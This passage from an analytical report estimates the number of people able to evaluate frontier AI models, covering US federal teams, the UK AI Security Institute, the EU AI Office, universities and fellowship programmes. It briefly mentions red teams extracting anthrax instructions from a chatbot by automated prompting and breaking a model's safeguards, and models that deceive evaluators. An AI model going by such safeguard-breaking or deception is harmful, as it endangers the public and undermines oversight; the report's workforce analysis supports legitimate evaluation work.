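NIST's own cost per post also supports this. At $522,000 a post, $84 million would pay for 161 people, close to the 164 to 174 that IFP's ratios imply. At the same cost, the limited centre would have about 50 people. NIST's request for 2027 would have produced a centre close to that size, adding 34 posts to a staff of slightly over 20 for a total of about 55.

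The costing's assumption about how long tests last is weaker. IFP expects most of the early work to go into building evaluations that "can run for many years before needing major updates", after which the staff who built them could move to other jobs. But UK AISI and METR have both found that models are outgrowing tests much faster than that. A centre that has to keep rebuilding its tests would need its 70 developers permanently.

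The costing also relies on help that other organisations may not provide. IFP leaves most tests of general ability to industry, and expects agencies such as the Energy Department to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Sharing that work is sensible because CAISI would struggle to hire its own weapons experts. However, if those agencies are also short of people, the centre would need more staff than IFP allows for.

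Money would not produce 149 qualified people either. McAleese found only 604 active full-time-equivalent technical staff in AI safety worldwide, so the equipped centre would be about a quarter as large as the field he counted. It could also hire only US citizens. IFP suggests special pay authorities for the most senior posts, which would help. Even so, a centre suddenly given $84 million would probably buy a lot of computing and contracts before it could hire a full staff. Representative Jay Obernolte puts the centre's needs higher, at close to $100 million a year, in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

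### Other federal teams

CAISI leads a task force called TRAINS, which brings together experts from several agencies to test AI for national security risks. According to NIST's March slides, its other members are the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the new name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The member list shows where the government expects to find relevant knowledge, but not how many people each agency contributes or how much time they spend on the task force.

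The NSA probably has the largest group of hidden evaluators. It breaks into foreign computer networks and protects sensitive American ones, so it employs many people who understand the attacks that cyber evaluations try to reproduce. Its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide for job seekers from Horizon, which places technical experts in government offices. Shortly before, an executive order had made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. NIST had only a consulting role.

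Someone at the NSA therefore has to help build and run that test, and those people belong in the narrow pool. LawAI found it difficult to estimate the agency's talent because so much of its work is secret. If 15 people there evaluate frontier models, the federal total is perhaps twice CAISI's 20, but if 150 do, CAISI is a small part of the total. No public evidence shows which number is closer to the truth, so a federal count that consists mainly of CAISI's 20 people could be several times too low.

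The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are large too, though less secretive. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons, and have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and access to some of OpenAI's models. One of LawAI's interviewees thought the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise, and that understaffing was less severe there than elsewhere, although they also had trouble recruiting.

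Most of the laboratories' scientists fit better in the wide pool, because they know the threats but would need machine-learning engineers for the elicitation. Anthropic's tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, divided the work similarly. The laboratories also have AI researchers, so they could form complete teams, but nobody has published how many.

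The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a lot of research by other organisations. Its SABER programme, for example, aims to test AI-enabled battlefield systems under attack. Contractors and university researchers may do much of the work on such programmes, so counting only DARPA's employees could miss many of the relevant people. Including them could double-count people who already appear under a university or company.

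In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an AI Corps. It recruited for technology skills in general, so that figure is not a count of evaluators. By the time LawAI wrote about the corps in 2025, a number of the recruits had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon, and was on its third acting director by mid-2026.

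| Federal team | Published staffing | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Slightly over 20, late 2025 (LawAI) | Testing frontier models |
| Other AI work at NIST | About 60 FTEs, 2026 (from NIST's budget) | Measurement, standards, deepfakes |
| NSA AI Security Center | None | Hacking and network defence |
| National laboratories | None for AI evaluation | Nuclear, chemical and biological threats, AI research |
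| DARPA | None for AI evaluation | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them |
| DHS AI Corps | About 50 hired in 2024, fewer since (LawAI) | General AI and software skills |

LawAI's interviewees said the government had many hackers and network defenders but few who also understood AI, and was particularly short of people who could manage projects combining cybersecurity and AI. One interviewee said biology experts were continuing to leave government, though some groups of them remained at NIST and the national laboratories.

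### Why no inventory exists

Federal personnel records would be of little help in counting evaluators, because they classify people by occupation and "AI evaluator" isn't an established one. NIST's advertisement for an AI research scientist, for example, gave the official job type as "IT Specialist", which could also describe someone who maintains an office network. The government could in principle ask every agency to list its evaluators instead.

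LawAI cites a 2023 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found significant problems in how the Defense Department identified its AI workforce, a broader group than people who can evaluate frontier AI systems. A 2021 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the department had AI talent, but that different parts of it organised their staff so inconsistently that the talent was difficult to find and use. If the department can't say who works on AI, it is unlikely to know which of those people could elicit a model's hidden abilities.

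Agencies have also had little reason to count the staff who can test AI systems. The White House requires them to appoint chief AI officers, whose job is to help their agencies adopt AI. An officer introducing a chatbot in a benefits office doesn't need to know how many colleagues could test one for its knowledge of pathogens. The White House has assigned a newer plan, for a reserve of AI experts, to the Office of Personnel Management, but it concerns people outside government and wouldn't produce a list of those already inside.

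Anyone counting federal evaluators would have to decide whom to include. Independent operators run the national laboratories, so a list limited to federal employees could leave out most of the people there. Task forces could lead to double counting. A cyber analyst who spends one day a week on TRAINS could appear on both the home agency's list and CAISI's, and be counted as two people instead of a fifth of a full-time equivalent.

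LawAI recommends that each agency begin with an inventory of its own people, recording their technical skills, their security clearances and whether they combine AI with another field such as biology. These inventories would cost far less than the $84 million centre and could identify qualified people the government already employs. They would need frequent updates, because many people have left NIST and Homeland Security since 2025. Much of the information would have to stay secret, because a list of the government's best model testers and their clearances would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

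## The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office

Nearly all of Britain's known government model testers work for one organisation, UK AISI, so they are easier to count than the American ones. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and calls itself the largest team of its kind in the world. The European Union's AI Office has fewer technical staff, but since August 2026 it has had the legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing, which UK AISI lacks.

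### How many people work at UK AISI

The AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. This is the latest total that comes with a breakdown. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in its annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, and the institute's *About* page also gives "100+". If the total stayed near 250, about 40% of the staff are technical.

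The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a much lower total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026. That figure almost certainly counts only technical staff. Otherwise the institute would have lost 60% of its people in nine months while its parent department was reporting growth.

The other 150 or so work on policy, strategy and operations. METR has only six operations staff for 27 technical ones, but UK AISI does many things METR doesn't. It briefs ministers, gives out more than £15 million in research grants, and has run the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety. A large support staff also lets researchers spend more time on research, which the institute advertises to applicants.

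Not all the technical staff are evaluators. The institute's research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence, where the work is mostly testing, as well as alignment, control and the resilience of society, where much of the work is looking for solutions. If between half and four fifths of the technical staff test models, UK AISI accounts for 50 to 80 people in the narrow pool. That fraction is a guess, but the range is probably right to within about 20 people. McAleese listed 50 technical FTEs for 2025, a little over half of the institute's own figure at the time, though this may have been close to the number of evaluators.

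### The British budget and the American one

UK AISI has an annual budget of £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. The newspaper reports £360 million of government backing, which must be a total for several years, since it is about five and a half times the current annual budget.

Two published comparisons with the US centre, CAISSI, appear inconsistent. A November 2026 Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, put the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer had put it at almost six times in July. The ratios differ mostly because the Associated Press counted only the US centre's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer also counted half of the centre's two-year loan.

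| Source | US budget | British budget as a multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |
| UK AISI's own figure | | | £66 million, or about $88 million |

The two implied British budgets are within about 12% of each other, a gap that rounding and exchange rates could easily explain. The loan's two-year term had ended by November, so $10 million was probably the fairer figure by then.

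Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. CAISI has about 20 people, and UK AISI has almost five times that number in technical staff and about 12 times in total staff. The ratio would fit if Transformer was comparing 100 British technical staff with an American centre of about 30. It also roughly fits the number of evaluators at each place, if 50 to 80 people test models in London and 15 to 20 do so at CAISI.

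UK AISI's £66 million budget, which includes the grants, comes to £264,000 (about $350,000) for each of its 250 staff. NIST's request for new posts at CAISI came to $522,000 a post. Estimating UK AISI's size from its budget and the American figure would give about 170 people, a third too few. Lower British salaries explain part of the difference. Computing may explain more, because UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion, and presumably doesn't have to buy all its computing out of the £66 million.

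The gap is likely to widen. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or about 36% over five. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will need people who understand both AI and biology, and UK AISI already has to compete for them.

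### What the institute pays

Most of the AI Security Institute's salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who have good ideas about controlling future AI agents but don't fit any current team. Each combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, so the institute's best-paid researchers would earn about half as much without the allowance. The institute also makes a pension contribution of nearly 29% of the base salary only.

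The UK AI Security Institute's top salary is about $193,000. That is more than the $169,279 NIST budgeted for its senior members of technical staff, but well below METR's starting research salary of $250,000. Companies pay far more than all three. According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government.

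Some also had to give up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion.

### Hiring from a standing start

The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's team had over 50 years of such experience combined, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The recruits' previous employers included DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research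 and academic centres.

In the second *Frontier AI Taskforce* report, Hogarth announced that the research team had tripled in size and had a combined 150 years of experience. The AI Safety Institute called this total its core performance measure, and it had reached 168 years by January 2024.

A team's total years of experience don't show its size, since fifty years could mean ten researchers with five years each or 25 with two. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* says the institute took on 23 new researchers after October 2023, yet the institute's total experience rose by only 18 years between November and January. Some of the 23 may already have been counted in November, many were probably early in their careers, and any departures would have lowered the total.

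The taskforce borrowed much of its early capacity from universities and other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director but kept an associate professorship at Oxford. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped to plan the research and returned to academic work after six months. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment. The taskforce also brought in outside organisations, including RAND, the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR, and had 11 partners by the second report. A government in a hurry can probably get its first tests done this way, but this hardly increases the world's supply of evaluators, because the same few people are working for one more client.

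Permanent staff were harder to persuade. The taskforce admitted that it couldn't match company salaries but told recruits that "we can compete on mission", Computer Weekly reported. The mission was more convincing because the prime minister backed it and companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, so researchers who joined would have something to test.

Practical arrangements mattered at least as much. The technical allowance let the institute pay more than civil service scales allowed, and Hogarth told Transformer that the founders had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. London already had a large AI industry, including DeepMind's headquarters, so many candidates didn't have to move.

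The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, whereas CAISI can employ only US citizens. However, some jobs require security checks that usually call for at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level of clearance usually calls for ten. A researcher who arrives from California can start on jobs that need no such clearance, but may have to wait years to see the most sensitive intelligence about attackers. UK AISI could therefore have 80 evaluators but far fewer who can work on threats that involve secret intelligence.

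### How long they stay

Nobody has published an average length of service. An older advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, was for recruits who could stay at least 24 months, and several of the best-known people left after about that long.

Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years of advising the government (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Geoffrey Irving joined from DeepMind in April 2024, became chief scientist, and announced in 2026 that he was moving back to California. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the job his favourite to date and gives family reasons for leaving. He plans to stay in the field by starting a nonprofit for alignment research. Gal is also no longer a research director.

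In 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott, who had run the UK AI Security Institute since it was a taskforce (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

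Senior people are easier to follow than junior ones and get more offers, so their two years may be shorter than average. But the average matters a lot to an organisation of this size. To stay the same size, it has to hire each year

hires per year = staff / average stay in years

An institute with 100 technical staff who stay two years must hire 50 people a year to maintain its size, nearly twice METR's entire technical staff. If they stay four years, it must hire 25. A government "tour of duty" is a good way to attract people who would never become career civil servants, but it means the institute must recruit continuously.

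In late November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no open technical jobs. The institute may have filled its technical posts, or it may still have been deciding how to spend the new money.

### What the staff produce

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By March 2026 the total was more than 30. Taken at face value, these figures mean the institute evaluated roughly 11 models a year after its first year, although its technical staff had grown.

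The most likely explanation is that each model now takes more work. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some expert probing. A large jump in ability leads to full red-teaming and sometimes studies with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. A model that would have stopped at the first tier in 2024 might go through all three today. The institute also does more research other than testing, and its two totals may not count models in the same way.

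A count of models also leaves out much of what makes the institute useful. Its staff wrote Inspect, free evaluation software that other governments and some leading AI companies now use, and published dozens of tests with it. This work saves time for evaluators elsewhere who use Inspect. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. It could work that quickly because its staff had already built tests.

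The institute's work on safeguards may have had the most direct effect. The New York Times reporter watched four specialists get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, partly by using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The same red team took about six hours to break through the safeguards on one of OpenAI's newest models. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. A few skilled people can evidently accomplish a lot, at least when the company cooperates.

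UK AISI has no regulatory power, so companies don't have to give it access to their models before release. Its researchers also don't receive information about how companies train their top models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and members of Parliament asked the prime minister about it (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Without access before release, the institute's evaluators can do little more than any other customer, so the number of evaluators makes little difference.

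### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission expected the office to employ more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). In autumn 2025 the office still had a little over 125 staff. It passed 140 in 2026, and Forkast put the number at roughly 165 that August.

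Most of these people don't test models. The European Commission says the office has lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, and that one of its six units deals with excellence in AI and robotics. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a mandate that goes well beyond enforcement.

The best figure for how many people at the European AI Office might evaluate models comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* reports her reply to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the Mythos revelations. She told a member of the European Parliament that the office's AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. "Most" of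 40 is at least 21, and 25 to 35 is a reasonable guess. The emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that only a few of them know much about biology or about models that deceive their evaluators.

| | UK AISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Roughly 165 (August 2026) |
| Technical staff on AI safety | Over 100 | Most of a unit of over 40 |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
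| Nationality of technical recruits | Almost any | EU citizens |
| Power to demand access to a model | None | Since August 2026 |

Transformer reported that the European AI Office had trouble hiring, largely because of problems that Britain had avoided. Pay scales were rigid, and applications took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there was unwritten pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the right skills and that many of those who do prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

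The two organisations also recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from UK AISI to the AI Office, and at least two people went the other way in 2025.

### New powers and a small staff

Since 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% that Transformer mentions is the AI Act's maximum for prohibited uses of AI. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, enough to fund UK AISI for 17 years.

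The office started by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with separate questions about safety and copyright (Forkast). If the safety unit's 40 people split the safety answers from 30 companies evenly, there would be about 1.3 people per company, including managers and lawyers. The unit will surely concentrate on the few companies with frontier models, but assigning five people to each of five companies would still take 25 people, which may be all or nearly all of its technical staff.

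An evaluation used for enforcement also has to meet a higher standard than one used for advice. UK AISI can tell a company that it found a weakness, and the company will usually want to fix it. If the AI Office relies on a test to justify a large fine, the company's lawyers and experts will look for mistakes in the prompts, the scaffold and the scoring. The evaluators will have to document everything and perhaps repeat the test. One contested case could occupy several of them for months.

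Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them, more than the whole office has now. Fewer might be enough if the companies cooperate, because the office can demand access and avoid the weeks that voluntary testers spend negotiating for it. The office can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

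### Employing evaluators and consulting experts

The AI Act gives the office two other ways to get expertise. One is a scientific panel of experts on general-purpose AI, who must be independent of AI providers. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places on the panel, with renewable two-year terms. The panel helps develop evaluation methods and can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The other is the Commission's power to appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

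The panel's 60 experts have other jobs, so their number can't be compared directly with the safety unit's staff. Assuming each expert gives two days a month, the panel would provide 120 days of work a month, about as much as six full-time employees. At one day each, it would provide as much as three. Few of the 60 would be elicitation engineers, since a panel chosen to advise on the whole subject needs many kinds of scientist.

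The other way is to pay contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. The work covered risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, and also included software for testing agents. If a skilled evaluator costs €300,000 a year with overheads, €9 million would pay for at most 30 person-years, and less after computing costs.

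Employees are usually easier to call on for urgent work than experts on a list. If the AI Office gets access to a worrying model and wants an answer within ten days, its own staff already have the tests, the computers and permission to see confidential material, and their manager can tell them to drop other work. A panel member may be teaching that week, may need days to learn the office's software, or may have a conflict of interest that nobody noticed until the company was named.

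A list of outside experts works better for rare knowledge. The office might need a specialist in one family of viruses for three weeks a year, but it could not attract such a person to a permanent job or keep them busy in one. An outside expert can also tell the office that its method is wrong, which is awkward for a junior official. But somebody on the staff has to know which expert to call, what to ask and whether the answer makes sense, so the panel is most useful to an office that already has good evaluators.

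The panel and the contractors add almost nothing to the world total, because most of these people are already counted under a university or, like METR's staff, under their own organisation. The panel mainly increases the number of people the Commission can reach. The office itself probably adds 20 to 35 people to the narrow pool.

### Other national institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have similar institutes, according to The New York Times and an OECD database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Australia's opened in 2026, after Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders there. Reliable current headcounts are hard to find for any of these institutes.

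In 2024 Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. That would pay for about 14 posts at NIST's cost per post, or 20 at UK AISI's average cost per employee, and only some of those people would test models.

Staff at other institutes are hard to count because of how their governments set the institutes up. France's brings together existing state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. China's counterpart is an association of universities and research institutes that were already working on AI. Anyone counting evaluators in either country would need to start with the member organisations and find out how much of each person's time goes to testing frontier models.

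## Universities, subject specialists and training programmes

The people in the wide pool who don't yet test frontier models are mostly academics who study language models, security engineers and scientists who also know AI, or recent graduates of research fellowships. Published figures for groups like these range from 131 university researchers to 28 million American "AI workers", so estimating their number largely means deciding which figures to ignore.

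### University researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 16 active academic groups, whose entries add up to 131 FTEs, or 22% of McAleese's technical total. Fourteen of the groups, with 106 FTEs, are in the United States. The other two are at Cambridge (15 FTEs) and Peking University (10 FTEs).

McAleese put none of the 16 groups in his "Evals" category. Six groups with 42 FTEs study the safety of large language models, which is probably the work closest to evaluation. A doctoral student whose work is finding prompts that get round a model's safeguards could learn to run an existing test within a month, but a theorist who studies how AI systems bargain with one another would need longer.

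Counting publications gives a much larger number. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4%, or about 1,300 papers, in 2025. Silva mainly argues that this research ignores harm to Black people, but the figures also show how far safety research has spread beyond the well-known groups.

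*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts authors as well as papers. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They found 9,634 authors whose matching papers were all about safety, 74 times McAleese's academic total. Only 1,233 of them (13%) had more than one such paper.

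Author counts overstate FTEs because one paper can have many authors who contributed little. If a student spends a year on a paper and seven colleagues each help for a week, the paper adds eight authors but little more than one FTE. The total also covers six years, so it includes people who have since moved to other subjects, and it mixes academics with staff at companies and nonprofits. Roytburg and Miller's broad idea of safety also includes making models robust to unfamiliar data, which might mean helping a car's cameras cope with snow.

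The figure of 1,233 is biased in the other direction because anyone with even one ethics keyword in their papers went into a "mixed" category, and prolific authors are more likely to have one. That category has another 2,328 authors with at least two papers.

The counts are much closer when papers are converted into working time. If each of the 1,300 safety papers in 2025 took one person between six months and a year, they would represent 650 to 1,300 FTEs across universities, companies and nonprofits, or one to two times McAleese's 604 technical FTEs. The time per paper is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for the 9,634 authors to represent that many full-time safety researchers.

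McAleese's list of groups probably undercounts researchers, especially in China. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, counts English-language safety articles by country, so it omits those published only in Chinese. Even so, its *AI safety* page lists 6,772 articles with a Chinese author from 2019 to 2024, 57% as many as the 11,829 with an American author. McAleese's academic groups have 10 FTEs in China, 9% as many as the 106 in the United States.

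ETO's worldwide total is less useful for counting evaluators. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, while Silva found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences over a similar period. ETO covers far more publications, and it warns that its model sometimes mislabels articles as safety research.

Academics also have less experience with frontier models than their publications might suggest. They can usually test a model only after its release, with the same access as other customers, and few could pay for repeated attempts at the most demanding tests. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so the researchers who write them should be good at tests that a computer can mark, but may have little practice at running studies with human volunteers or reading long transcripts for signs of cheating.

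If half of the 1,233 repeat authors still work at universities, and half of those know language models well enough to switch to testing them, universities add roughly 300 people to the wide pool. McAleese's 42 FTEs in language-model safety groups are a reasonable lower limit. The upper limit is harder to set but is probably well under 1,000.

### Starting from the whole AI workforce

Another approach is to start with everyone who works in AI and narrow the number down. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has shown how much the result depends on who is counted as working in AI.

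CSET argues that the term "AI workforce" mixes people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose work AI may change. Counting by occupation includes everyone with a relevant job title, even if only some of them build AI, and misses AI developers with unexpected titles. Counting by skill can be just as misleading, because researchers often classify a job as AI work if its advertisement lists a single AI skill. Employers may list such skills because they are fashionable, and some advertise jobs they don't intend to fill.

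CSET's earlier method counted workers in 54 occupations, including non-technical ones. Murdick, in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, reports that these occupations accounted for about 9% of American employment in 2019. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, applied that older definition to recent data and got nearly 28 million people. Their new definition gave about 519,000.

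The researchers counted a job only if it contributed directly to the technical development of AI systems. A project manager on a team building a model would count, but a cloud database administrator would not. Experts labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand. The researchers then wrote over 60 labelling rules, used them to label another 50,000 advertisements, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on the result. The classifier found 1.6 million AI development jobs among 484.6 million American advertisements posted since 2010.

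To get from advertisements to workers, they calculated for each occupation

AI developers = people employed × share of advertisements that are for AI development

and added up the results. For data scientists the share was 52%, so 100,000 employed data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. This assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI.

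The classifier correctly sorted 99 of 108 test advertisements. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but wrongly accepted seven of the other 63. Its error rate on ordinary advertisements must be far lower, because at the test's rate it would have wrongly accepted over 50 million of them. But even if it wrongly accepted only one in a thousand, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million matches, or 30%, would be false.

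The same problem would be much worse for evaluators because they are so rare. Suppose 500 of the 519,000 AI developers evaluate frontier models, and a classifier finds all 500 but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It would return nearly 5,700 names, and only about one in eleven would be an evaluator.

Guessing the percentages isn't much better. The table starts with CSET's 519,000 and applies three invented but plausible filters.

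| Filter | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Works closely with large language models | 10% | 30% |
| Has seriously tested their abilities | 1% | 5% |
| Could get a frontier model to show its full ability | 10% | 30% |
| People remaining | 52 | 2,336 |

Each guess varies by at most a factor of five, but together they produce a 45-fold range. Starting with 28 million and using the same percentages would give an answer 54 times larger. The method also leaves out everyone outside the United States, and virologists and penetration testers who don't build AI. Adding up organisations and named groups misses people too, but readers can check the entries.

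### Security, biology and chemistry specialists

The best niche count is for AI infrastructure security. Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), published it in January 2026 in a post called *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. She estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced work on five problems, equivalent to something like 40 to 60 FTEs. The problems are:

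- protecting models from theft and tampering
- controlling who can use a model, to prevent misuse
- verifying what computing hardware is being used for
- getting work safely from AI systems that may be untrustworthy
- preventing, detecting and stopping rogue deployments of AI agents

Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each had contributed. The ranges for these problems in her appendix total 88 to 150 contributors, which fits her total of 120. She calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says she probably missed independent and non-public research. She doesn't explain in the post how she converted 120 people into FTEs, but the figures imply that they spend a third to a half of their time on this work.

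The 40 to 60 FTEs don't include people who red-team models or test their hacking abilities. Chaver left this work off the shortlist because she thought it had enough money, talent and attention. The people counted would still be valuable in an evaluation, because they know how to contain a dangerous model while others test it.

Her appendix gives a more relevant figure for evaluation itself, of 70 to 80 contributors to work such as building hacking benchmarks and setting up decoy systems that attract AI agents. If they also spend a third to a half of their time on it, they amount to about 23 to 40 FTEs. Many probably work at the testing organisations already in the narrow pool, so these FTEs shouldn't be added to it.

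Demand for security skills is high elsewhere in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) cites an analysis in which nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. Zurek also found very few training programmes for AI security. A security engineer who knows AI may therefore be qualified to join an evaluation but have several better-paid offers.

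There seems to be no equivalent count of people who combine AI with biology or chemistry, and McAleese's technical table has no category for either. As an illustration, if a dozen companies, government bodies and nonprofits test models for biological risks, and each employs two to five people who know both fields, the total is 24 to 60. Most of them would already be in the narrow pool. The wide pool would gain mainly academics and biosecurity researchers who use AI in their own work, and nobody has published how many of them understand language models well enough to help.

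There are many more ordinary biologists, and many of them could write good test questions with help from an AI specialist. Chemistry seems to have fewer evaluators, since even the organisations that test for it tend to put it in the same team as biology. MATS, a training programme, introduced a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, but a single track is unlikely to produce more than a few dozen people a year.

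### What training programmes produce

Research fellowships are the usual way into AI safety. They pay people to work on a project with an experienced mentor, typically for about three months. The MATS programme trained 446 fellows in its first four years, about 112 a year. For summer 2026 it had around 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection process. It is moving from two cohorts a year to three, so it could soon train about 360 people annually if the cohorts stay that size.

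Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She takes the acceptance rates from her own unpublished research, and had been in the field for only four months when she wrote the review.

Some people do more than one fellowship. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes and found that 12% of the alumni had already done another fellowship. Subtracting that share from Zurek's estimate leaves about 1,750 to 2,200 newcomers a year. Clay's data cover only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to mention minor programmes, so the overlap could be larger.

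That is a very large number of newcomers for a field in which McAleese found 604 technical FTEs. At his growth rate of 21% a year, the organisations on his list would add about 127 FTEs in a year, or about 270 at 45%, the highest rate consistent with his two tables. Jobs also open when people leave, and fellows can go to universities, policy organisations or companies outside the table. But unless McAleese missed most of the field, there cannot be enough technical safety jobs for all these graduates.

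About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations or companies. Zurek reports that Clay also found around 80% for several programmes, but Clay relied partly on subjective judgement about which jobs counted. MATS and the programmes Clay studied are more selective than most, so 80% is probably too high for the 2,000 or more people graduating in 2026.

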